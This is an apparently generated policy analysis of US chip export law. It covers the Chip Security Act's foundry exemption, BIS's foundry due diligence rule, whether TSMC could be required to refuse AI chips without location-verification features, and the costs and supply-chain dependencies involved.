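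Companies further down the supply chain don't get the same protection. Amkor and SPIL package and test chips, and Foxconn builds them into servers, but none of them clearly "fabricates" the chip in the sense of the clause. If one of them shipped a covered product across a border, Commerce could treat it as an exporter with a full duty to secure the chip, even though TSMC, which receives the complete layout, would have no such duty.

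### What foundries might still have to do

A rule about what the bill *directs* Commerce to do is weaker than a prohibition. Another rule of construction preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers, under the 2018 statute or any other law. Commerce already uses its export powers to make foundries screen the chips they produce for certain customers, and the exemption would not change those rules. A foundry could object that Congress clearly meant to exempt it. This argument would be strongest if Commerce imposed the chip security requirements on foundries under the new law itself, and weaker against an order that relied on older powers. The bill also adopts a section of the 2018 statute that exempts most export-control decisions from the usual federal rules on judicial review, so a foundry might find it hard to bring the case.

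The bill would also require foundries to give Commerce information on request. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of each covered chip abroad, and could demand information for it from anyone involved in a chip's "design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export, or licensed transfer". The Congressional Budget Office, which analysed the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, identified this requirement as the bill's only mandate on private companies. It doesn't count licence conditions as mandates, because no company has a right to an export licence. It expected companies to have the information readily available, and put the cost below $214 million a year, the threshold at which a private-sector mandate counts as large.

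TSMC knows how many chips it made, though it would seldom know who ended up with them. A count of finished chips could help Commerce notice when TSMC made more than the designer ordered. Commerce would have to show that it needed the count to maintain its record of exported chips, and the bill doesn't settle whether the count is needed for that.

The power to demand information from manufacturers is new. The exemption had appeared by July 2025 in *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025), a marked-up draft of a replacement text, where it covered "any requirements of this Act". A discussion draft from August, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), has almost the same wording. Both drafts required information only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation, and neither had a clause preserving Commerce's other powers. By June 2026 the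 exemption had narrowed to "chip security mechanism requirements", the power to demand information extended to manufacturers, and the preserving clause had been added. Foundries would still not have to secure the chips, but they might have to help Commerce track them.

### How the feature itself faded from the text

While foundries became easier to question, the duty to put anything in a chip weakened. The original bill, *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025), would have required covered chips to be "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms within 180 days. The July 2025 draft changed this to "secured by" and allowed a year. The new wording could be met without putting anything in or on the chip, for example through an annual visit from an auditor. The August draft still called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". The June 2026 text drops this phrase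 from the main requirement and instead requires the mechanism to show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip.

The drafters also dropped more ambitious ideas. The July 2025 mark-up contains passages on studying "workload verification" (checking what a chip is computing) and on changing how illicitly acquired chips function, but the August draft contains neither. They correspond roughly to usage metering and operating licences, so the bill has moved away from every governance feature except the location check and the attested identity that supports it. Enhancements also became optional, since Commerce "shall" require any it identified under the August 2025 draft but "may" require those it finds appropriate under the June 2026 version.

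The June 2026 wording made a location check easier to require. The 2025 drafts did not direct Commerce to mandate a "hardware-based" location check. A company could have argued that this limit covered any location check on an H100, because the chip signs its replies with a key stored in fuses. The 2026 wording applies the limit only to checks that need physical changes to hardware, and a check on the H100 needs none.

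That limit may not hold for later enhancements, because it covers only location verification, not, for example, tamper sensors. The bill also permits enhancements without ordering them, so a rule about what the bill directs Commerce to do applies less strongly to them. Commerce could plausibly require tamper sensors in the early 2030s if they didn't hinder the chip's operation. The designer or exporter would then need new work from a packaging firm or foundry, but the bill would still not direct Commerce to impose the requirement on the foundry.

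### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since disputed this. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, in which he said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course implement tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

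NVIDIA's conduct is better evidence of feasibility. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States (newer companies that rent out AI computing) would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. NVIDIA would be unlikely to require the software if it didn't work. The bill also limits Commerce's first rule to feasible techniques and allows audits, which need no new technology. The complaint about feasibility is therefore weak, at least for recent NVIDIA chips. It would be fairer to call the software untested, because smugglers trying to defeat it are a much harder case than customers who run it willingly.

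Opponents also worry about lost sales. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial communications satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. He fears the same result for AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

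The satellite case shows that export rules can drive buyers away, but those rules imposed a full weapons-licensing regime, a much heavier burden than a location check. The Huawei figures are for China, where the United States already restricts sales of American chips, so they are weak evidence of whether a buyer in India, for example, would reject an NVIDIA chip because it had to report its location. The article's criticism also covers two other chip bills, which would restrict sales directly.

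Supporters reply that a country can export more freely when it can see where its chips go. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) that anyone exporting advanced chips needs confidence that the Chinese military won't end up with them. Huizenga has defended the bill as a way of "scaling up best security practices". In return for industry's compliance, the bill requires Commerce's reports to include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips that carry the mechanisms. Because these would only be recommendations, a company would have to pay for compliance before knowing whether it would gain any sales.

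### Status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (*GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, Ripon Advance). In July, senators prepared to attach it to their version of the defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which covers exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). By November the Senate version included all three, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

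On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the final defence package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Maggie Eastland reports in *Business Standard* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Both chambers still have to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century, and the White House could still press for changes. In 2025 a lobbying effort led by NVIDIA and backed by the White House got a different chip bill removed from that year's package.

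The people who spoke to Eastland said that the bills had undergone "minimal changes", but Congress had not yet released the package's text, so whether the foundry exemption survived is unconfirmed. It probably did, because it was in the House drafts of July 2025, August 2025 and June 2026, and none of the reported changes concerns foundries. The main reason for doubt is that the bill reached the final package through the Senate, whose version may be worded differently from Huizenga's.

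## Can the foundry be made to refuse chips that lack the feature?

The Chip Security Act would exempt foundries from its main duty, but older export rules already make TSMC turn down some orders. Those rules depend on how powerful a chip is and who designed it, not on whether it has governance features. But they show how much control the United States has over a factory in Taiwan. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could conceivably adapt them to stop foundries from making AI chips without a required feature.

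### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The United States uses its foreign direct product rules to regulate chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Singapore, even though they never enter the United States. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that these rules cover foreign-made goods, even those with no American content, if they are the direct product of American software or technology, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product.

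The rule for advanced computing chips dates from October 2022. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), producing advanced chips requires American technology, software and tools. If so, the rule covers practically every factory that could make a leading AI chip.

The rule applies to the goods, so TSMC doesn't have a general duty to obey American regulators. It has to find out whether each advanced chip needs a US licence for its destination, much as an exporter in California would, and it breaks US law if it ships a chip without a required licence. It also depends on American tools to run its factories, which gives it a strong reason to comply. Since January 2025 the regulations have stated that BIS can notify a single company that particular foreign-made goods fall under the rules and need a licence. BIS could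 therefore impose a new requirement on TSMC by letter if a foreign direct product rule already covered the goods.

### How TSMC-made chips reached Huawei

Sanctions had stopped TSMC from working with Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that sells Ascend AI chips. According to TechSpot, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC.

An outside company discovered the chips in autumn 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened a Huawei 910B accelerator and found a piece of silicon made by TSMC, Claims Journal (2025) reports. The South China Morning Post reported that the silicon matched a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, and the US government blacklisted the company in January 2025, according to Verdict.

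By then, Huawei had probably received a great many chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in August 2026 that Huawei had obtained "millions" through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024. Both figures are allegations rather than audited counts.

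No public evidence shows that TSMC knew where the chips were going, and TechSpot describes the supply as apparently inadvertent. US guidance at the time was for foundries to be suspicious of products that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips use. BIS later concluded that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order silicon that looked harmless and hire another firm to package it into a more powerful product that the foundry would never see.

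Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. TSMC evidently hadn't paid such a fine by February 2026. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) ranks that month's penalty against Applied Materials, a chip equipment maker, as the second-highest in BIS history. The highest was presumably the $300 million that Seagate paid in 2023 for shipping disk drives to Huawei. No settlement with TSMC appears to have followed.

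Checking customers' names against a blacklist would not have stopped these orders, because Sophgo was not on the list until after TechInsights had found the chip. Checking the design would have worked better, since a chip's performance doesn't depend on who orders it. But a foundry can't tell from the design where the chip will end up, and the same chip may be legal for some buyers and not others. A foundry trying to prevent smuggling therefore needs to know about both the customer and the chip.

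Customer checks are much less useful for governance features. NVIDIA would pass any background check, but TSMC still wouldn't know whether NVIDIA's next GPU contains a location check. The designers that governments most want to bind are mostly large, well-known companies with real products and long records of compliance.

### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with what lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. The earlier guidance had left foundries to notice suspicious orders. The new rule makes them assume the worst about every advanced chip until someone BIS trusts provides evidence to the contrary. For each order, the foundry goes through the following steps:

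1. It checks which manufacturing process it is using. The rule covers logic chips made on a "16/14 nanometer" process or a more advanced one, and any logic chip whose transistors are not flat. The foundry knows this without opening the design.
2. It presumes that the chip belongs to the top category of restricted AI chips and is meant for data centres.
3. It looks for evidence that can overcome the presumption.
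4. If it finds none, it treats the chip as restricted and complies with every licence requirement for that category.

The category depends on "total processing performance", the number of trillions of operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is enough to put it in the top category. A score of 1,600 is also enough if the chip has at least 5.92 points per square millimetre.

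A foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways. One is to use a datasheet, or another statement of the chip's performance, from a designer that BIS has approved or that counts as "authorised". The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Broadcom and Google's parent Alphabet. To join the list, a designer must give BIS details of its ownership and products, sign a certification that it will follow the rules, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

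Authorised status is a temporary alternative for designers that BIS has not yet vetted. It is open to companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, provided they have no parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The designer must agree to give information to the foundry, which sends it to BIS every quarter along with the number of chips sold. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire on, for example, whether the customer lacks a website, is overpaying, or has refused to say who will use the product. The foundry must investigate any "yes" before going ahead.

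The other two ways rely on counting transistors. The foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and state that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or an approved packaging firm (there were originally 24) can package the chip and make the same statement. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text doesn't cover 2028, when the 35 billion limit would presumably continue. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, far above all these limits.

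The foundry can estimate the count without looking at the circuit:

transistors on each piece of silicon = greatest density the process allows × area

Suppose a process can fit 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. A 250-square-millimetre piece of silicon then counts as 25 billion transistors and passes, but two of them in one package count as 50 billion and fail. The formula tends to overestimate, so a designer with a borderline chip may want a more exact count, which the foundry can get by running standard software on the layout file. One paragraph of the rule applies the presumption to chips "below" the limits, but BIS's explanation uses "exceeding", so "below" is almost certainly a drafting error.

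BIS chose these measures because a foundry can verify them. It acknowledged that contracts could prohibit a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance can be hard to judge from the file. Counting transistors avoids both problems, but it works only because AI chips are unusually large.

### Is the rule in force?

The foundry rule is in force, and BIS tightened it in November 2026. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, had noted in a mid-2026 review that the rule remained in effect. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, which reports Moolenaar's letter, states that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That announcement actually concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of worldwide limits on chip exports that BIS had also issued in January 2025.

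The confusion was understandable because the two rules were connected. The foundry rule made TSMC presume that a chip was restricted, but it was the AI Diffusion Rule that required a licence to ship restricted chips anywhere in the world. If BIS didn't enforce that requirement, it was unclear whether TSMC could send unpackaged chips to an unvetted designer outside China without the new checks. Moolenaar asked BIS to clarify this, though he also wrote that foundries had generally been complying.

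In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a deadline for chip designers from 13 April to 31 December. After 31 December, a designer can be authorised only if it has applied for full approval, and only for 180 days after applying.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption and makes it harder to overcome. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) explains that the change affects designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in any of three overlapping groups of countries, each of which includes China. These designers can now overcome the presumption only if BIS has approved or authorised them, and a low transistor count is no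 longer enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips.

TSMC reportedly reacted immediately, and by 22 November it had put several shipments on hold, for both Chinese and other designers, while it checked whether they complied. The account comes from an unnamed source who spoke to Nikkei Asia, and TSMC has not confirmed it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* points out that manufacturers have used 14- and 16-nanometre processes for about ten years and that such chips are found in phones, televisions and cars. If the account is right, the United States can make a foundry refuse chips within days, but the foundry may also hold back many chips that the government did not want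 to stop.

### Extending the presumption to governance features

BIS has not proposed using the presumption to require governance features, so the rule considered here is hypothetical. Suppose a foundry had to presume that a chip was restricted unless its designer certified that it carried an approved feature, such as a location check. Taken literally, this rule would require the feature in every modern phone processor. BIS would have to apply the performance test first, so that only chips in the restricted AI category needed a certificate.

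The certificate would serve a different purpose from the evidence that foundries collect now. A datasheet overcomes the existing presumption by showing that a chip is not a restricted AI chip, which no accurate datasheet could show for the H100. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a foundry such as TSMC now needs a licence to transfer a restricted AI chip anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. BIS could also require a licence for an approved designer's AI chip unless the designer had certified that the particular product contains the feature.

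BIS has already made exports easier for companies that meet conditions. In January 2026 it moved to case-by-case review of sales to China of chips such as NVIDIA's H200 if the exporter met certain requirements. The foundry exemption in the Chip Security Act probably wouldn't prevent the extension, though BIS would have to rely on powers that predate the Act.

The designer would have to provide the main certificate. Only the designer knows what each block in the layout is for and which firmware will control it, and for most features it also holds the key that signs the firmware. The current approval process is a reasonable starting point. An approved designer's application already counts as a continuing statement, so the company must promptly report any important change. If this rule covered governance features, NVIDIA would have to tell BIS about any firmware update that switched off the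 location check.

The designer's certificate would not be enough by itself, because the feature may not work until a test contractor loads a key or blows a fuse. BIS could require a second statement from the packaging and test firm, as it already accepts transistor counts from approved packagers. The foundry could also state that it made the chips from the certified layout and report how many it made.

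| Company | What it could honestly certify | When it should be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The layout contains the feature, the firmware uses it, and the test instructions switch it on | The feature is missing, or the designer's own instructions leave it inactive |
| Foundry | It used the certified layout and made a stated number of chips | It used a different layout, miscounted, or ignored signs that the certificate was false |
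| Packaging and test firm | It loaded the keys and completed the steps that switch the feature on | It skipped a step that the designer had ordered |

In the least demanding version, TSMC would know almost nothing about the feature. The designer would give BIS a digital fingerprint of the layout file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), and TSMC would check that the file it received matched. This would keep the design secret and take very little time. The check would catch a designer that certified one layout and sent TSMC another, but not a designer that certified a layout without the feature.

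A stricter version would have TSMC search the chip's layout for the circuit. The existing rule already allows a foundry to run software on the layout to count transistors, so this kind of inspection might also be possible. But recognising a working signature checker among tens of billions of transistors is much harder than counting them, and the designer would have to show TSMC what to look for. Even then, TSMC would not know what the firmware does with the circuit or whether the key ever reaches the chip.

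The number of chips might be the most useful thing a foundry could report. BIS could compare it with the number of keys the designer had registered, and a large surplus of chips would suggest that some had left the factory without a working feature. To do this for most leading AI chips, BIS would have to extend the current quarterly reports, which cover authorised designers but not approved ones such as NVIDIA.

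The current rule suggests how BIS might divide the blame for a false certificate. A datasheet from an approved designer overcomes the presumption for the foundry, so a foundry that relied on one in good faith would have a strong defence, though it would still have to resolve any warning signs. TSMC would want this protection in writing because, in the Sophgo investigation, it faced a possible fine of $1 billion over chips it had apparently supplied by accident. Too little protection might lead TSMC to refuse good chips to be safe, but too much would leave it no reason to look closely at a doubtful certificate.

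Most of the liability would therefore fall on the designer. This would deter NVIDIA, which has a great deal to lose, but would hardly deter a shell company that could close once its chips shipped. BIS would have to accept certificates only from designers it had already vetted, so the foundry would again have to check its customers, this time to decide whose certificates it could accept.

This also limits how much the extension would achieve. The United States can already give orders directly to NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, so telling TSMC to ask them for a certificate would add little except a second record and a count of chips. The extension would matter more for foreign designers that American officials cannot easily inspect or fine but that need TSMC to make their chips, because access to the factory would be their main reason to obey.

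### Are foundries good gatekeepers?

The main argument for using foundries is that there are few of them. TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS. BIS said it made foundries file the quarterly reports because only a few of them can make the most powerful chips and each works with many designers and packaging firms. A chip is also easier to stop at the factory than to find later, when it may be in a server in Malaysia under a shell company's name.

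Foundries are also hard to replace. A designer that dislikes a rule can't take the same layout to another foundry, because few others have a comparable process and each has its own cell libraries. The designer would have to redo much of the physical design. Most of the equipment needed to build a new leading-edge foundry is subject to export controls.

The best argument against requiring foundries to refuse chips that lack the feature is that foundries know too little. A foundry can measure a chip and count how many it makes, but it can't readily tell what a circuit is for, and its contract may forbid it to try. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, finds that the rule already puts the heaviest compliance burden on foundries and doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce it. This is a good reason not to make TSMC judge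 whether a feature works, but a much weaker objection to having it match certificates and count chips.

Customers also have to trust a foundry with their most valuable designs. If TSMC regularly searched layouts for a foreign government, designers would worry that their secrets might leak to that government or to competitors. The fingerprint version avoids most of this problem but requires trusting the designer's certificate.

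Sovereignty is a harder problem. The United States would be telling a Taiwanese company not to make a chip for, say, a French customer, even if the chip was legal in both Taiwan and France. Other governments also have reason to be suspicious of the features. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip, which NVIDIA denied. CSIS also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan to put encryption keys accessible to the government into consumer devices. European and Asian companies responded by marketing more private alternatives. If Taiwan adopted the requirement under its own law, part of the objection would no longer apply, but a French customer would still be subject to a rule its own government had not made.

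CSIS fears that buyers will turn to chip companies in Europe and Israel that can present themselves as neutral. This is a serious objection to a rule that binds only American designers, but a much weaker one to a rule at the foundry, because a European or Israeli designer would generally need the same few factories to make a competitive AI chip. Foundry rules already affect Israeli designers. They can't qualify for authorised status, and Holland & Knight expected them to face immediate disruption in November unless BIS had already approved them.

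A designer could escape such a rule only by finding a capable foundry that would ignore it, and the most likely candidates are in China. The United States tries to slow these foundries' progress by restricting the equipment they can buy, but some restricted equipment still reaches them. In February 2026, Applied Materials received a $252 million penalty for making 56 illegal shipments of chipmaking equipment, worth about $126 million, to the Chinese foundry SMIC.

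## How does reliance on a foundry's process and capacity affect the designer?

Few designers can do without TSMC, so a rule that made foundries refuse chips without the required governance features would be powerful. A designer could also use this dependence as an excuse for leaving a feature out. Designers can use only the fuses, memory cells and design rules that their foundry supports (process dependence), so a designer might argue that TSMC doesn't offer the parts the feature needs. Designers also compete with the foundry's other customers for wafers and packaging slots (capacity dependence), so a designer might argue that a redesign would make it lose its place in the production queue.

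### What the process allows

A designer can add ordinary logic, such as a signature checker, without asking the foundry for anything new. TSMC supplies files for two automatic checks on the layout. One, the design rule check, confirms that the factory can print every wire and gap, and the other compares the layout with the designer's own circuit diagram. Neither check depends on what the circuit is for, so a design that never included a licence checker could pass both.

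Other parts depend on the physical behaviour of the process. A fuse has to blow cleanly at a voltage the chip can supply and stay blown for years. Designers therefore prefer "silicon-proven" blocks, which someone has already made and tested on the same process. In 2025 TSMC's catalogue had about 93,000 libraries and design blocks, some from outside partners. A designer can develop its own fuse or sensor instead, but it would normally have to make and measure test chips first.

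The clearest gap is in rewritable memory. A usage meter must keep its total when the power goes off, and the obvious place to store it is in rewritable memory on the chip. TSMC makes two suitable types, but at the time of its 2025 annual report neither was ready for leading AI chips, the newest of which use a 3-nanometre process. Resistive memory had passed TSMC's tests at 12 nanometres and was in development at 6. Magnetic memory had passed at 16 nanometres and was in development at 12 and 5.

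A designer could work around this by keeping the total on a small separate chip, made on an older process and mounted in the same package, though an owner might then attack the connection between the two chips. The main chip could also count use by blowing one-time fuses. Suppose it has 10,000 spare fuses and a working life of five years, or about 43,800 hours. The fuses will last if the chip blows one for every 4.4 hours of use. It should blow each fuse at the start of a period. Otherwise, an owner could avoid using up any fuses by restarting the machine just before each period ends. However, this would overstate an honest owner's use by up to 4.4 hours at each restart.

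A regulator should therefore specify what the meter must do and leave the choice of memory to the designer. If the rule required rewritable memory on the processor itself, a designer using TSMC's 3-nanometre process would have a valid excuse for not complying.

### Changing foundry or changing the design late

A designer that moved to Samsung or Intel to get a part that TSMC lacks could keep its original design code. But its engineers would have to rebuild the netlist from the new foundry's gates, lay it out under different design rules, and recheck that every signal arrives on time. They would also need new versions of the blocks that rely on the old process, including the fuses that hold the chip's identity key. A designer in a hurry might leave out a security block that nobody had yet proven at the new foundry.

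Moving a design between closely related processes at the same foundry is much easier. TSMC designed N3C, a cheaper version of its 3-nanometre process, so that customers could reuse existing blocks with "minimal design effort". Moving to a new generation takes more work. TSMC's A16 process builds on the design rules of its 2-nanometre process, yet the company published a procedure for moving analogue circuits from one to the other.

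Petrie and Aarne estimate that an integrated guarantee processor would take one to four years, which is a rough guide to how long a major security change takes. A small block of logic would take less time if engineers added it early. After tape-out, even a small change can require new masks and new wafers, which take months to process. Designers often include spare gates in a layout so they can fix mistakes by changing only the wiring, but they are unlikely to leave enough for a signature checker of 9,000 gates. In August 2024, NVIDIA told investors that it had changed a mask for its Blackwell GPU to get more working chips from each wafer. Press reports at the time put the delay at three months or more.

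### The queue for wafers and packaging

TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC puts its 2025 share at 40% because it also counts packaging, testing, mask-making and integrated manufacturers in the market.

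Both figures cover all logic chips, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," an analyst says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). That is fair for the main accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, but it overlooks Huawei's Chinese-made chips.

These four companies now compete for the same production lines. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected demand to push TSMC's 3-nanometre lines past 100% of their normal capacity in late 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). AI chips took just under 60% of the wafers from those lines in 2026. SemiAnalysis projected 86% for 2027 and expected TSMC to need at least two years to catch up with demand. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*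 (2026) reports that NVIDIA and Apple still dominated the allocation in September, although Amazon was gaining 3-nanometre capacity.

Designers also have to wait separately for advanced packaging. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm and news outlet, forecast that customers would need about 180,000 a month in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. DIGITIMES also expected 85.8% of that year's high-end cloud AI accelerators to use TSMC's packaging. If TSMC meets its target and the forecast is right, the packaging shortage could ease during 2027, probably before the wafer shortage.

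Test equipment, which companies also use to load each chip's secret key, is scarce too. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and its successor, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. Loading a key would probably add little test time, but the shortage gives a designer one more reason not to do it.

### Alternatives to TSMC

Intel has begun to win some of this work. In November 2026 it announced its first outside customer for the 18A process but did not name it (Rojas 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). The same week, Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS (Shilov 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use EMIB for some accelerators in 2027 and Google to follow in 2028.

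NVIDIA may also give Intel part of the work on Feynman, its 2028 GPU generation. According to HotHardware's *Intel Reportedly Wins Slice Of NVIDIA's 2028 GPU Chip Packaging*, Intel would do up to 25% of the packaging and make some of the silicon that handles input and output, while TSMC would still make the main processor. The report relies on unnamed supply-chain sources, and neither company had commented.

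Data enters and leaves an accelerator through the input and output silicon, so a designer might reasonably put the root of trust or a guarantee processor there. Under this division of work, an American factory could then make the governance feature even though TSMC made the rest of the chip. But two companies would be packaging the same product, so a regulator would have to check key provisioning and count finished chips at both.

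Neither Intel nor Samsung could soon replace TSMC for a designer as large as NVIDIA. Intel's packaging business is still small. Analysts cited in TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) expect the newest version of its EMIB technology to provide the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, or about 7–9% of TSMC's target. Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 to make Tesla's AI6 chip, and PurePC's *NVIDIA dywersyfikuje łańcuch dostaw układów AI* reports that Qualcomm has held talks with it about 2-nanometre chips.

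### Who could pressure whom

TSMC's largest customer provided 19% of its revenue in 2025, up from 12% in 2024. TSMC does not name the customer, but Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* identifies it as NVIDIA. Analysts cited in MacRumors' *Nvidia Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer* (2026) estimate that in 2026 NVIDIA will pay TSMC about $33 billion, or 22% of TSMC's revenue, and Apple will pay about $27 billion.

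Each company could therefore do the other serious harm, but NVIDIA would be hurt sooner. It has no other source for its main processors, while TSMC could sell much of NVIDIA's share of wafers to Google, Amazon and AMD, though probably not all of it at once, because the memory that AI chips need is also scarce. TSMC also has a long-term reason to keep its largest customers. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), and needs customers who will fill the new factories for years.

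Customers have more bargaining power when TSMC has factories to fill. Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Apple-TSMC*, recount that TSMC bet $10 billion in 2013 on Apple's promise to use a new generation of factories. By early 2026 even Apple had to compete for capacity, according to Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* (2026). NVIDIA could still ask for a new kind of fuse or memory and expect TSMC to consider it, but a start-up would probably have to choose from the existing catalogue.

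### The cost of a security block and the cost of a delay

A small security block takes up very little of a large chip. For example, a 1 mm² block would occupy 0.125% of an 800 mm² chip. Estimating the cost in money requires several assumptions, most of them chosen for illustration.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's yearly payments to TSMC | $33 billion, the estimate for 2026 |
| Share of those payments that rises with chip area | All of it, which overstates the cost |
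| Manufacturing defects | 0.1 per square centimetre |
| NVIDIA's yearly revenue | $213 billion, a forecast for fiscal 2026 reported by Parameter |
| Share of revenue from the delayed product line | 50% |
| Share of the delayed sales that NVIDIA loses for good | 10% |

If every chip grew by 0.125%, NVIDIA would pay about $41 million more a year. A larger chip is also slightly more likely to contain a defect. At 0.1 defects per cm², the block's one square millimetre (0.01 cm²) adds 0.001 defects per chip. About 0.1% more chips would fail, which would cost about $33 million and bring the total to $74 million a year.

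A one-quarter delay would postpone about $27 billion of sales ($213 billion × 50% ÷ 4). If NVIDIA permanently lost a tenth of those sales, it would lose $2.7 billion in revenue, or about $29 million per day of delay. A year's worth of extra silicon therefore costs about as much as the revenue lost in two and a half days of delay, or the profit lost in about five days if half of that revenue were profit.

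The result doesn't depend much on the price of masks. Even at $50 million, also an assumption, a new set would cost less than two days of lost sales. The size of the feature matters more. Petrie's off-switch, which has 10,000 security blocks and uses 0.5% of an H100's transistors, would take up roughly 4 mm² of this chip. That would cost about $300 million a year, as much as ten days of delay.

The largest AI processors are already close to the maximum area that a lithography machine can print at once, about 858 mm². To make room for a governance feature, the designer might have to remove something else, such as a few arithmetic units. If the feature took up 1 mm², the loss of performance would still be very small.

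A requirement announced before engineers finish a design would cost the designer little more than the extra chip area, but a change demanded after tape-out could impose most of the cost of a delay. The Chip Security Act allows two years for requiring an enhancement. If officials published the technical details early in that period, designers could probably add a small logic block in time, though a new kind of memory might take longer.

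### Priority orders

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can make companies accept contracts "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense" and fill them before other orders. The president can also control the distribution of scarce materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers using these powers to direct computing resources to a government AI project, but notes that experts dispute whether such broad uses are feasible without approval from Congress or the courts.

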